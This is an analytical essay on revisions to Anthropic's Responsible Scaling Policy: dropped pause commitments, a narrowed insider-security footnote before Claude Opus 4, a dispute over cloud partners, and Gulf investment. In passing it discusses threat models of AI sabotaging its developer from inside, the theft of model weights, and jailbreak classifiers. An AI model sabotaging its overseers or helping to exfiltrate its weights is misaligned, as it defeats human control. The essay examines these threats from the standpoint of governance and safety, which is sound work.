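Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Until then, it had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

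Anthropic cited a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so one company that pauses alone may achieve little. If careful companies stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

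This argument follows closely from the founding one in *Core views*. Anthropic made the pause commitment in 2023 even though it knew it had competitors. Either its view of the collective action problem had since changed, or it took the downsides of a pause more seriously as a pause became more likely.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, explains what replaced the old commitment. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if competitors did not have them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead over them. Its lead may rarely be large enough. In the autumn of 2026, for example, Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI and had no clear lead to use for a pause.

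Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause the biggest change in the new policy. The earlier commitments were explicit, though the footnote about competitors made them conditional. Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in version 1.0, and in version 2.1 it still said it would pause training if a new model was as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not in place.

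The policy's commitments were much vaguer above ASL-3. Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked the required safeguards, but it never clearly defined the safeguards for ASL-4, so neither the company nor its critics could have said exactly when a pause was due. The commitment to define each level early was meant to prevent this. Dropping it weakened the promise to pause well before Anthropic abandoned that promise too.

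Williams and Freund report a second justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a good argument for changing the rules. It is also a remarkable admission, though not evidence that any declaration was wrong, because Anthropic had asked the public to rely on those declarations since 2023.

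On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, similar to AI R&D-5, which applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The change also removed Anthropic's duty to show that it had reduced the risk of misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

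Anthropic also removed the ASL-4 promise shortly before it would have applied, about seven weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4. Both cases fit the critics' suspicion that Anthropic keeps its rules until they become inconvenient, but they also fit the company's account, because people usually find out what is wrong with a rule when they have to apply it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already decided to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it released one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the day of its statement. It was therefore still doing much of the analysis that AI R&D-4 would have required, although it no longer had to conclude that the risk was acceptable.

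Version 3.0 also weakened Anthropic's security plans. Under version 2.1, a model that crossed AI R&D-5 would have needed at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states. RAND's comparable standard, Security Level 4, now appears only among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself promised ambitious research projects on security. It did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did.

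According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic removed two subjects from the policy without explanation. Version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and it no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had never made a formal threshold but had promised to keep assessing. They suggest that the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If so, it soon changed its mind about cyberattacks, because the federal bill it drafted later in 2026 named them as one of three dangers that could justify halting a model.

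Anthropic disclosed the main change, the largest retreat in the policy's history, much better than it had disclosed the end of the finance clause. It stated which kind of commitment it was giving up, gave its reasons in the policy's introduction, and called the new version a comprehensive rewrite. Karnofsky also defended the change at length in public.

### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic added two kinds of public document to compensate for the removed commitments. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists the company's goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse and public policy. Anthropic wrote that these were "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it would grade itself. It hoped that publishing them would force it to do work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities, and said it would try not to weaken a goal just because it was failing to reach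 it.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met two of its goals by launching its ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for carrying out the projects. Both goals were fairly easy to achieve, so meeting them is weak evidence of how the company will treat a goal that requires a sacrifice.

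Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk, including any the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must estimate the overall danger and explain why it believes the benefits justify it. The company published one of these reports in August 2026.

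Covering internal models is an improvement, since a developer may use a dangerous model for months before the public hears of it. But a Risk Report doesn't require a company to stop when risks are unacceptable, as the old commitment did. The company can report that the risk is too high and carry on.

In version 3.1, also in April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. This reassured readers who thought version 3.0 had ruled pauses out, but it added no obligation. The company also clarified that the research threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers, which could double well before progress did. Anthropic said neither edit significantly changed the substance of the policy, and this time it published a redline. After further small revisions, the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026.

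### How GovAI's researchers judged the new policy

Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, wrote that their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative but became more positive as they studied it. They worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because under the old commitment, going ahead without safeguards would have done more damage to its reputation. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have moved governments to act, and they doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

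They still preferred the change because of the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and actually paused, but they already thought this unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and used the footnote about competitors to avoid pausing, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought that if Anthropic was not going to keep the promise, dropping it and explaining why was clearly better than evading it.

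This reasoning is weak because it treats Anthropic's unwillingness to pause as a fixed fact. A promise is supposed to change what a company does by giving it something to lose if it does otherwise. If observers excuse a company from a commitment because they never expected it to keep it, no voluntary commitment can have much force. Williams and Freund partly acknowledge this, noting that Anthropic had given people the impression that its pause commitment was binding and had not corrected them, so some now trust its other commitments less. Supporters who believed that Anthropic would not push the frontier had a similar complaint in 2024.

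They also worried that other companies might now weaken their own safety frameworks without adding the same transparency. Eleven had adopted such frameworks since Anthropic published the first. They thought Anthropic could have promised more without much sacrifice, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its roadmap goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. And because outside review of Risk Reports was mandatory only in narrow circumstances, they concluded that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework". Anthropic partly addressed this in version 3.2, which let the trust request an outside review.

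The laws that grew out of these frameworks do little to make the RSP binding. Anthropic issued a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under those laws. The RSP remains voluntary, and breaking it would mainly damage the company's reputation.

Williams and Freund also concluded that if no company can safely pause alone, as Anthropic argued, only rules that bind all companies can solve the problem, so Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic's draft federal bill that autumn fell short of what this argument requires, but Dario Amodei's principles of November 2026 came closer.

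## The security rule changed eight days before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic rewrote a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), narrowing the group of thieves it had promised to protect its more dangerous models from. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model the promise covered. The next day Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, suggested that Anthropic might have been breaking the old rule when it wrote the new one, though outsiders still cannot tell whether he was right.

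### What the standard protects

The footnote belongs to the ASL-3 Security Standard, the part of the ASL-3 safeguards that protects a model's weights from theft. Theft is hard to undo because the company cannot get a stolen copy back.

The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights". It covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out the company. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would add little to the harm these excluded attackers could already do.

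### The old footnote and the new one

The footnote qualifies the words "internal employees". In version 2.1 of the policy, from 31 March, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk", except from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". These would be employees working for a foreign government in a very skilful operation. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised controls only against "basic insider risk" and excluded every insider who was sophisticated or working for a state.

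The new footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are basic. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so an expert hacker in the finance department who cannot get that access counts as a basic insider.

Suppose an engineer who keeps Claude running for customers is in debt and decides to sell the model. She can request a few hours' access to the servers that hold the weights. The March footnote required Anthropic to guard against her because no government was involved, but the May footnote did not, because she could request access. The table compares her with other possible thieves.

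| Who tries to take the weights | Version 2.1, March 2025 | Version 2.2, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An office worker without access to the servers, for money | Covered | Covered |
| The engineer, for money | Covered | Not covered |
| The engineer, recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Not covered if the operation is highly sophisticated | Not covered |
| A criminal gang that has stolen the engineer's password | Covered | Covered |

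The new exclusion of insiders working for states probably mattered little, because the main text of both versions already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising its staff. Excluding employees with access who act for themselves, a competitor or a criminal was a much bigger change.

### The steps the policy prescribed

Both versions of the policy prescribed the same sequence:

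1. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are not satisfied that a model is safely below every threshold, Anthropic must adopt the ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model does not need ASL-4.
2. Staff write a Safeguards Report arguing that the company meets the ASL-3 standards. The same two executives decide whether it does, and share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.
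3. If Anthropic cannot meet the security standard immediately, it must find interim measures that give the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on a separate, isolated network. If that fails, it must delete the weights.

The security rules apply to storing a model as well as releasing it, so Anthropic had to meet them once its executives could not rule out ASL-3, which may have been well before release day. If that was before 14 May, the company had to provide the protection described in the March footnote until it replaced that footnote.

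### What Anthropic did before the release

Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safe enough for ASL-2, although it had noticed some improvement on proxy tasks for biological weapons work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after that launch the company decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready early and learn from using them.

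Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that a person could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible", Obsolete reported.

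In its announcement on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It said it had adopted them proactively and might remove or adjust them if further testing showed the model did not need them.

By release day, Anthropic's policy required the ASL-3 protections because the company had said it could not rule out that the model needed them. Calling the measures precautionary could obscure that requirement, though Anthropic did start preparing earlier than it had to. Neither document says when Anthropic reached that conclusion. If it did so in April, the policy had required the stricter standard for weeks. If it adopted the protections before finishing its assessment, the requirement may have begun only shortly before the release.

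### The protections it put in place

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. Some of them would hinder the engineer in debt, even though the policy no longer required protection against her. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. An employee acting alone would therefore have to deceive a colleague or bypass the system.

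Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the secure systems where it keeps the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a slow transfer gives the company time to notice a theft. For example, a one-terabyte model would take 100 days to copy at ten gigabytes a day. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult.

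In the report, Anthropic was fairly candid about other weaknesses. It expected its first attempt at ASL-3 to be imperfect and listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Security staff made up 5.2 per cent of its employees, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent the standard anticipated. Outside auditors had examined the initial design of the controls and suggested important improvements, but the report does not include their findings.

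The other part of ASL-3, the Deployment Standard, guards against misuse by customers. Anthropic's main protection here was Constitutional Classifiers, AI models that were a version of the automatic filters it had planned in 2024. The company wrote down which requests about weapons it prohibited, which were sensitive but could be legitimate, and which were clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them.

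The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first. They mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past all the protections, because a person building a weapon would need help with many steps over a long period. Anthropic was less concerned about single facts that anyone can look up. It also ran the slower monitoring it had planned and paid outsiders to report new jailbreaks. It aimed to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one, by generating many variations of the attack and training on them.

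Before the release, Anthropic ran a version of the reward scheme with the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing turned up a few potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company said it had found remedies. This evidence comes from Anthropic, but the safeguards were substantial, and no law required the company to build them. Greenblatt said he appreciated them but objected to the company lowering its security bar at the last minute.

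### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt first considered how many people the new footnote might exclude. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many employees could access one. He guessed that the phrase might cover anyone who could work with the weights other than through a restricted, trusted interface. If so, the exclusion could apply to a large share of the technical staff.

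He also thought that weaker protection against employees would weaken protection against outsiders, because criminals commonly hack an employee and use their access. This objection has some merit, although controls such as requiring a second person's approval would help against both stolen accounts and dishonest employees. Even if Anthropic kept those controls, it no longer had to make them strong enough to stop an employee with access.

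The change would also make it harder for employees to hold the company to its policy. Staff can judge its defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the March footnote, an engineer who saw an easy way to do so had good grounds to report a breach, but under the new one, managers could answer that the standard did not cover theft by someone in her position.

Greenblatt worried that Anthropic's security measures had met only the new standard, and that the company had been out of compliance until the change took effect. Anthropic presumably had its ASL-3 security ready, or nearly ready, when it found that Claude Opus 4 might need it. If that security met the March standard, he argued, Anthropic had little reason to lower the standard eight days before the release.

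He recognised that Anthropic might have complied throughout. It might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or deleted every copy of the weights outside secure storage until the rule changed. A late security review might have found a weakness that Anthropic covered with temporary measures. The executives might also have made their decision about the model after 14 May, which would have been technically compliant, but he thought delaying the tests until a weaker rule was in force would be especially bad.

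Greenblatt's suspicion is reasonable but far from proven. Companies often discover that a rule is impractical when they first have to certify that they meet it. While preparing for the release, Anthropic may have realised that it could not honestly claim strong protection against employees who worked with the weights every day, and corrected the policy. Whether it broke the old rule depends on when it made its decision about the model and what protections it had on that day.

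Outsiders could not check either fact, and this troubled Greenblatt more than the immediate danger. He did not think temporarily weaker security for Claude Opus 4 was a very big deal, but he thought outsiders should not trust policies like the RSP to protect the public without, at a minimum, more outside visibility, audits and published risk assessments.

He also said that other companies had worse security commitments. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Claude Opus 4 to cross the ASL-3 threshold, and that their protections were much worse. He credited Anthropic for a public page that tracked and explained changes to its policy. The comparison with other companies matters to anyone choosing between them, but it does not show whether Anthropic followed its own rule.

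Garrison Lovely, who had criticised the missing ASL-4 definition on release day, thought the security change was the more significant retreat. He was probably right about its practical effect, since the change reduced what Anthropic had to do for the model it was releasing that month.

### Anthropic's explanation

On the policy's web page, Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision" and described the old and new exclusions. It also published a marked-up copy and gave its reasons in the changelog. Greenblatt said Anthropic had weakened its requirements "quietly", which is a little unfair because the company disclosed and explained the change. But few readers would learn from "minor revision" that the company had stopped promising robust protection against any employee with access to the weights. In its list of attackers on 22 May, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders outside the standard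 without mentioning that it had excluded most of them eight days earlier.

The changelog treats the weapons threshold and the AI research threshold separately. On weapons, Anthropic said the main danger is many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. It argued that the relatively few employees who could steal the model did not change the risk significantly.

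The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, since a jailbreak posted online can reach thousands of people in a day, while a dishonest employee might sell the model to a single buyer. But Anthropic can fix a jailbreak. It could not take back stolen weights once the thief published them, and anyone could then run the model without its safeguards. Greenblatt added that a thief might want the model for commercial reasons and that it could then spread widely. He still had some sympathy for Anthropic's position on this threshold.

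Anthropic argued that, at the threshold where AI could replace an entry-level AI researcher, the dangers generally come from the AI sabotaging the company from inside and do not depend on theft. Greenblatt disagreed, because a less careful developer or a hostile state could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. He thought this threshold should probably require ASL-4 security.

Greenblatt had the better case here. Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard at this threshold, and there would be little reason to require a standard meant to prevent theft if theft were largely irrelevant. ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every model up to the next AI research threshold, a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A model close to that threshold would be very attractive to thieves.

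Neither reason explains the timing, since both would have been just as valid on 31 March, when Anthropic published version 2.1 with the old footnote. Avoiding delays to research is a plausible motive. When a reader asked why Anthropic would resist stronger security, Greenblatt answered that it can really slow research down. For example, a company might need a randomly chosen colleague to inspect every command that someone runs on the weights, or might need to cut its offices off from the internet. This would be a legitimate reason to limit the standard, but the changelog does not mention it.

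### The dispute over cloud companies

The footnote mattered again in November 2025. Anthropic runs Claude in Amazon and Google data centres and had just announced a similar arrangement with Microsoft. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. Anthropic had promised to withstand attacks by corporate espionage teams.

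Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton then added privately that the May change dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, also said the May change put this threat outside the policy's scope. He doubted that such companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

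Habryka answered that "insiders" plainly meant Anthropic's own staff. After discussing the question with roughly five to fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, he had concluded that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He estimated that readers would expect the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but that the broader reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported him, and said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

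Habryka's reading fits the policy better, because the footnote explains the phrase "internal employees" and the standard deals with partners' data centres separately. His claim that Anthropic had broken the policy is less certain, because he inferred how good the partners' security was from the number of locations and ordinary industry practice. He put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6 per cent, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

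Karnofsky later gave a narrower account. He thought Anthropic still had to withstand attacks from people at partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He believed the company was highly protected against them, but said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details. The footnote does not make this distinction, because it refers to access to systems that process the weights, not permission to use the weights. Six months after the change, a senior figure at Anthropic and an attentive critic still disagreed about whom it excluded, so the revision was not as minor as the company had called it.

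### What would settle the compliance question

The most useful evidence would be the date the executives decided they could not rule out ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. If it was 14 May or later, the old footnote never applied to the model. If it was earlier, the question would be whether Anthropic already met the March standard or had interim measures that gave the same assurance. The Safeguards Report should help answer that, especially if staff wrote a draft before the footnote changed. Records of who could access the weights during those weeks, and of who proposed the change and why, would also help.

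An auditor could check most of this without revealing anything useful to a thief. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised something similar, an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could have established the order of events, though the review would not have judged whether the security was good enough. The company had also promised to periodically publish information about internal reports of possible non-compliance.

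Anthropic had not published a result for either promise by late May 2026. Its policy page, last updated on May 26, mentioned no outside review of its conduct in May 2025 and no shortfall in security before the footnote changed. Anthropic had reported its own breaches in October 2024, so the lack of a similar notice is weak evidence that it found none. It could also mean that nobody looked, or that the company considered the matter too minor to publish. Under the policy, breaches that seemed to add minimal risk could go to the board in a quarterly summary.

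Anthropic's later disclosures were not designed to answer this question. The audits it described on release day covered its initial design for ASL-3 and its general security certifications. Its Risk Reports do not cover whether it followed an earlier version of the policy. In March 2026 the company published a revised procedure that gives employees more ways to report possible violations, but those reports stay inside the company unless it releases them.

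The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are outside the company's management, should already have much of the evidence. The policy required the company to consult the Trust about the new footnote and to share the Safeguards Report with the trustees before going ahead with Claude Opus 4. The trustees in office that month could therefore have asked why the rule had to change first.

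## Investment from the Gulf states

In July 2025, Anthropic decided to seek money from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, two states with hereditary rulers. Dario Amodei explained the decision in a message to staff and admitted that it would probably enrich dictators. He had publicly argued that democracies should control how powerful AI arrives, and in 2024 Anthropic had reportedly turned away Saudi money on national security grounds.

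Critics took the message as proof that Anthropic had given up its principles for money. The change was smaller than they claimed, because Anthropic had already let an Abu Dhabi fund buy a large block of its shares. But Amodei's main argument, that Anthropic would fall behind without the money, could also be used to justify much larger concessions.

### The sale of FTX's shares

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, it still owned the Anthropic shares it had bought for $500 million. The people running its bankruptcy put the shares up for sale in early 2024 to repay customers, and several sovereign wealth funds wanted to buy them. Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia, according to unnamed people quoted in CNBC's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024). One of them said executives had cited national security.

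The founders were not running the sale but could reject buyers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explains. They did not plan to reject other sovereign funds, and the UAE's Mubadala was one fund considering an investment, according to CryptoRank's summary of CNBC's reporting.

In March FTX sold two-thirds of its stake in Anthropic to about two dozen investors for $880 million. Data Center Dynamics reported that the biggest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a sovereign fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, in the UAE. It bought 16,664,167 shares for $500 million, or about $30 each. The next biggest buyer, the trading firm Jane Street, spent less than $100 million. At the reported valuation of $18.4 billion at the time, the Abu Dhabi fund's shares amounted to a little under 3 per cent of Anthropic.

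The $500 million went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic gained nothing from the sale. But it could have objected, and it had already ruled out Saudi Arabia, so it evidently found Abu Dhabi acceptable. Nobody at the company publicly explained why it treated the two differently. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both American security partners under hereditary rule, and a general objection to authoritarian money would have covered both. Anthropic may have had a specific worry about Saudi Arabia, but the sources who described the refusal did not say what it was.

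### Amodei's earlier view of democracies and AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024, Amodei wrote that democracies needed to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world", because authoritarian states might otherwise overpower them and might use AI to abuse the rights of their own people. He proposed that a coalition of democracies build a lead by developing AI quickly, protecting its supply chain and limiting its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

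This argument is mainly about who controls the technology, and a democracy can still control it if a foreign fund holds a small stake in one of its companies. But the essay also treats authoritarian power as one of the main dangers of AI. Readers could reasonably expect its author to be wary of giving authoritarian governments a large share of the profits, since that money would also add to their power.

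### The need for Gulf capital

WIRED obtained the staff message and reported on it in July 2025. Amodei estimated that Middle Eastern investors had "easily $100B or more" to offer and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without access to it. He called the likely benefit to dictators "a real downside" but wrote that a company could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success.

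His estimate of the need was reasonable at the time. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had $1.2 billion in revenue and a $2.1 billion operating loss in the first half of 2025. Six weeks after the message, the company raised $13 billion from all its investors in a large funding round, and $100 billion was more than seven times that amount. OpenAI was already using Gulf money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investment fund, had joined it in Stargate, a project to build enormous data centres.

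By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The two rounds that MGX had joined by then brought in $95 billion from all investors, and Anthropic could have returned all of it and still had more than $36 billion. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that when the company went public in November, investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

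These figures suggest that the Gulf funds made raising money easier, but not that Anthropic would have fallen behind without them. They don't prove Amodei wrong, because he could not have known in July 2025 how fast revenue would grow. Anthropic also needs more money than it has in cash. Mowshowitz estimated from the prospectus that it had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, several times everything it had raised, and added that it would need more.

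### Gulf investors in each funding round

The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign fund, was the first Gulf investor to appear after the message. Anthropic's September 2025 announcement listed it among more than fifteen "significant investors", though it was not one of the firms that led the round.

MGX had a more prominent part in the next round, as one of five co-leads behind Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue (Anthropic, 2026). TechBriefly (2026) reported that Qatar's fund took part again. In May MGX joined an even larger round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to The National (2026). MGX also bought more shares when the company went public.

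| Date | Transaction | Gulf investors | Amount they paid | Size of the whole transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sale of FTX's shares | ATIC Third International (Abu Dhabi) | $500 million | $880 million, paid to FTX |
| September 2025 | Series F funding round | Qatar Investment Authority | Not announced | $13 billion, at a valuation of $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G funding round | MGX (Abu Dhabi) and Qatar Investment Authority | Not announced | $30 billion, at $380 billion |
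| May 2026 | Series H funding round | MGX | Not announced | $65 billion, at $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | MGX | Not announced | $81.3 billion, at about $1.5 trillion |

The prospectus does not give the missing amounts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* noted that it discloses only Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, as significant shareholders and does not individually name investors with less than 5 per cent. So no single Gulf fund appears to hold 5 per cent.

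MGX probably owns between 1 and 5 per cent of Anthropic. The lower limit comes from its paper gain, which its spokesperson put at roughly $20 billion after the listing (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*). That gain is about 1 per cent of Anthropic's valuation of around $2 trillion, and MGX's shares must be worth more than the gain alone.

Abu Dhabi's total may be larger, because Fitzgerald also named the Abu Dhabi Investment Council as a backer. The 2024 buyer may also still hold its shares, which would probably be worth tens of billions of dollars even though later rounds diluted its stake. In that case, Abu Dhabi may have made more from the shares bought in the 2024 sale, which Anthropic only allowed, than from the rounds Anthropic invited it to join.

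These reports mention no Saudi fund. Ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, Fortune (2026) named sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the company's backers. Anthropic seems to have kept to its 2024 refusal of Saudi money, though a small Saudi investment could have gone unreported.

### Passive investment and data centres

Amodei told staff that Anthropic wanted purely financial investment from the Gulf states. He distinguished this from putting large training data centres there, which Anthropic had opposed. He objected to the data centres because he thought authoritarian governments could use part of the AI supply chain to gain military strength or leverage over democracies.

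The distinction makes sense, because a state that hosts a data centre has the chips on its territory and possibly the weights of a frontier model too. It could seize the building, cut off the electricity or send in its intelligence service. Anthropic's security standard would offer little assurance, because it does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company. A fund with a 2 per cent stake can sell it or collect part of any profits, but it cannot run Claude without Anthropic's permission.

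American law on foreign investment uses a similar test. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews such deals, can examine even a small stake in a business with sensitive technology if the investor gets a board seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a role in important decisions. An investor with none of these is much closer to what Amodei meant by a purely financial investor.

Outsiders cannot fully check whether the Gulf funds were passive before the listing, because Anthropic's investors' rights agreement was still private in early October 2026. Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to see financial information and to buy into later rounds. But a single Gulf fund among dozens of investors would have had little chance of choosing on its own the one director whom preferred shareholders elected.

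Investors in the offering have limited say over the company, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Each Class A share, the kind sold to the public, has one vote, while the founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes.

Public figures suggest that a Gulf fund owning 2 per cent of Anthropic, all in Class A shares, would have about 1.8 per cent of the votes. Amazon's 14.7 per cent of the company amounts to 33.9 per cent of the non-voting Class N shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Class N must therefore make up about 43 per cent of all the stock, which leaves Class A with about 57 per cent of the stock and 49.9 per cent of the votes. The founders could outvote the fund even if every other outside investor sided with it.

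### Influence without votes

Amodei acknowledged in a message to his staff that Gulf investors could gain soft power even without formal rights, because the implicit promise of money in later rounds could make their requests a little harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to more than a financial investment. He proposed to see how much it could raise on purely financial terms and to hold firm if investors asked for more.

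He described the danger candidly, but his only safeguard was an intention. He did not describe a limit on the Gulf's share of a funding round, or a rule that the board or the trust must approve the investment. Companies usually become dependent on an investor gradually. They take the money, plan their spending around more of it, and find out how much they need it when the investor objects to something.

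An investor's influence depends on whether Anthropic could replace it. Amazon and Google get no votes from their 28.4 per cent of Anthropic, but they provide the cloud computing that Claude runs on, and Anthropic could not quickly replace them. MGX and Qatar's fund supply money, which Anthropic could get from other investors.

By November 2026, Anthropic was in a stronger position than investors, who needed its goodwill. Bankers told prospective buyers that existing backers would get priority in the listing, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported, so a fund that wanted more shares had reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting stock to technology companies that it treats as strategic partners. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia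 and TSMC Partners. No Gulf funds were among them, which fits Amodei's description of those funds as financial investors.

Gulf investors' soft power over Anthropic was a more realistic worry in 2025, when the company was smaller and losing money, and it could become one again. If markets fell while Anthropic still owed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, a Gulf fund willing to invest a large sum would have much more bargaining power.

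### Whether the frontier argument has a stopping point

The argument from competition is the weakest part of the message. Amodei told staff that, without a central authority to block them, AI companies were in a race to the bottom in which they gained an advantage by getting ever closer to Gulf governments. He thought most competitors were now willing to put their largest training runs in the region, which put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and that Anthropic had to make up some of the difference in a less objectionable way.

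Anthropic had hoped to start a race to the top, but in seeking investment from the Gulf states it was at least partly copying its rivals. It justified the decision with its founding argument for staying at the frontier.

The same reasoning applies equally to the data centres that Amodei refused. If a competitor trained a better model in Abu Dhabi because electricity is cheap and the government helps to pay for the chips, refusing to build there would make it substantially harder for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. Amodei took the money to avoid that same disadvantage. Competition alone therefore doesn't justify accepting the investment but refusing the data centres. That also requires the argument that the AI supply chain should be kept out of authoritarian hands. Amodei believes both arguments, but he did not say how large a competitive disadvantage Anthropic would accept to keep the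 supply chain out of those hands.

Anthropic's later actions cast some doubt on whether it would accept a large one. In February 2026, it gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause training. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow its development on its own and expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI.

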